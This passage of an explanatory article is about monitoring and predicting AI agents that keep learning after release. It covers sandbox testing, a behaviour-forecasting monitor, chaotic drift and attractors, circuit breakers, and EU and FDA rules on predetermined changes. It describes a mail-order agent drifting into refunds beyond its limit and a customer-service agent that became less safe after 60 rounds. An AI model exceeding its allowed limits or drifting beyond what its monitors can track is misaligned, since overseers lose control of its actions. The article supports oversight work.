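Before release, testers would run many copies of the agent in a sandbox, a controlled environment that imitates months of work. Some copies would follow a script, some would interact with simulated users, and others would choose their own next steps. At regular intervals, the testers would pause the learning, measure what each copy can do and how it tends to behave, then resume it. The results would show how often ordinary use leads to bad behaviour and how much effort an attacker would need to cause it.

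These runs would also provide training data for a monitor that predicts an agent's later behaviour from its current state and upcoming experiences, and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. For the mail-order company, the monitor might warn that a copy which has just received three high ratings for refunds is likely to exceed the limit within two weeks.

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two obstacles, both familiar from the study of physical systems. One is chaotic sensitivity, in which tiny differences grow exponentially:

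$$|\delta_t| \approx |\delta_0|\, e^{\lambda t}$$

Here δ₀ is the initial difference between two copies, δ*ₜ* is the difference after time *t*, and λ is the rate of growth. If differences double every week, a difference of 0.1 per cent grows to about 100 per cent in ten weeks. Measuring the agent's state ten times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about three weeks, and weather forecasts are limited in the same way.

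The other obstacle is that an agent may settle into one of several stable patterns, called attractors. The mail-order agent might normally make few unrequested refunds. But if it ever made many, customers could come to expect them and give low ratings when they got none, and those ratings would keep the agent offering refunds. A sandbox whose simulated customers never learn to expect refunds would miss this second pattern. Even a realistic sandbox can miss rare patterns. If one history in 500 leads to a bad pattern, there is an 82 per cent chance (0.998¹⁰⁰) that it will not appear in 100 sandbox runs.

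A single example can prove that either problem exists, but good runs can't rule it out, however many there are. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue from analogy and say that only experiments can show how serious the obstacles are for real agents. The customer-service agent behaved well for 60 rounds and then suddenly became less safe, which is some reason to take the obstacles seriously.

They suggest designing agents that are easier to predict. Under a contractive update rule, two copies with slightly different histories become more alike as they learn from the same experience. Gated adaptation stops an agent from accumulating experience beyond the period for which forecasts are reliable. A circuit breaker pauses learning or restores an earlier state when the monitor can no longer track the agent. Rebuilding would partly help, since it returns the weights to the tested model every four weeks.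 But differences in the log would survive each rebuild and could keep growing.

### Rules for systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act covers systems that learn after release. Providers of high-risk systems must have them assessed for compliance, and reassessed after any substantial modification. *Article 43* makes separate provision for learned changes that were documented and "pre-determined by the provider at the moment of the initial conformity assessment". Under *Recital 128*, such changes should not count as a substantial modification if the assessment covered them.

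The recital describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out" and doesn't mention weights. Under that wording, an agent that changes its behaviour through a notes file could count as a learning system, just like one that retrains itself. Freezing the weights would not then let a company avoid the question of whether its agent is a learning system.

The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Stand-alone high-risk uses include employment, education and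 credit assessment. An agent that only answers questions about kettles would probably not count as high-risk, but one that decides which customers can buy on credit might.

The United States has a similar arrangement for medical devices. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each. In non-binding guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

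Both systems require a developer to say in advance how a product may change. This suits a rebuild with a fixed starting model, procedure and limits on behaviour. A provider could specify that it will retrain every four weeks on approved lessons, and release a version only if it refuses harmful requests as often as the original. Writing such a plan would be much harder for an agent that may learn anything from anyone, whether it keeps the lessons in its weights or in a file.
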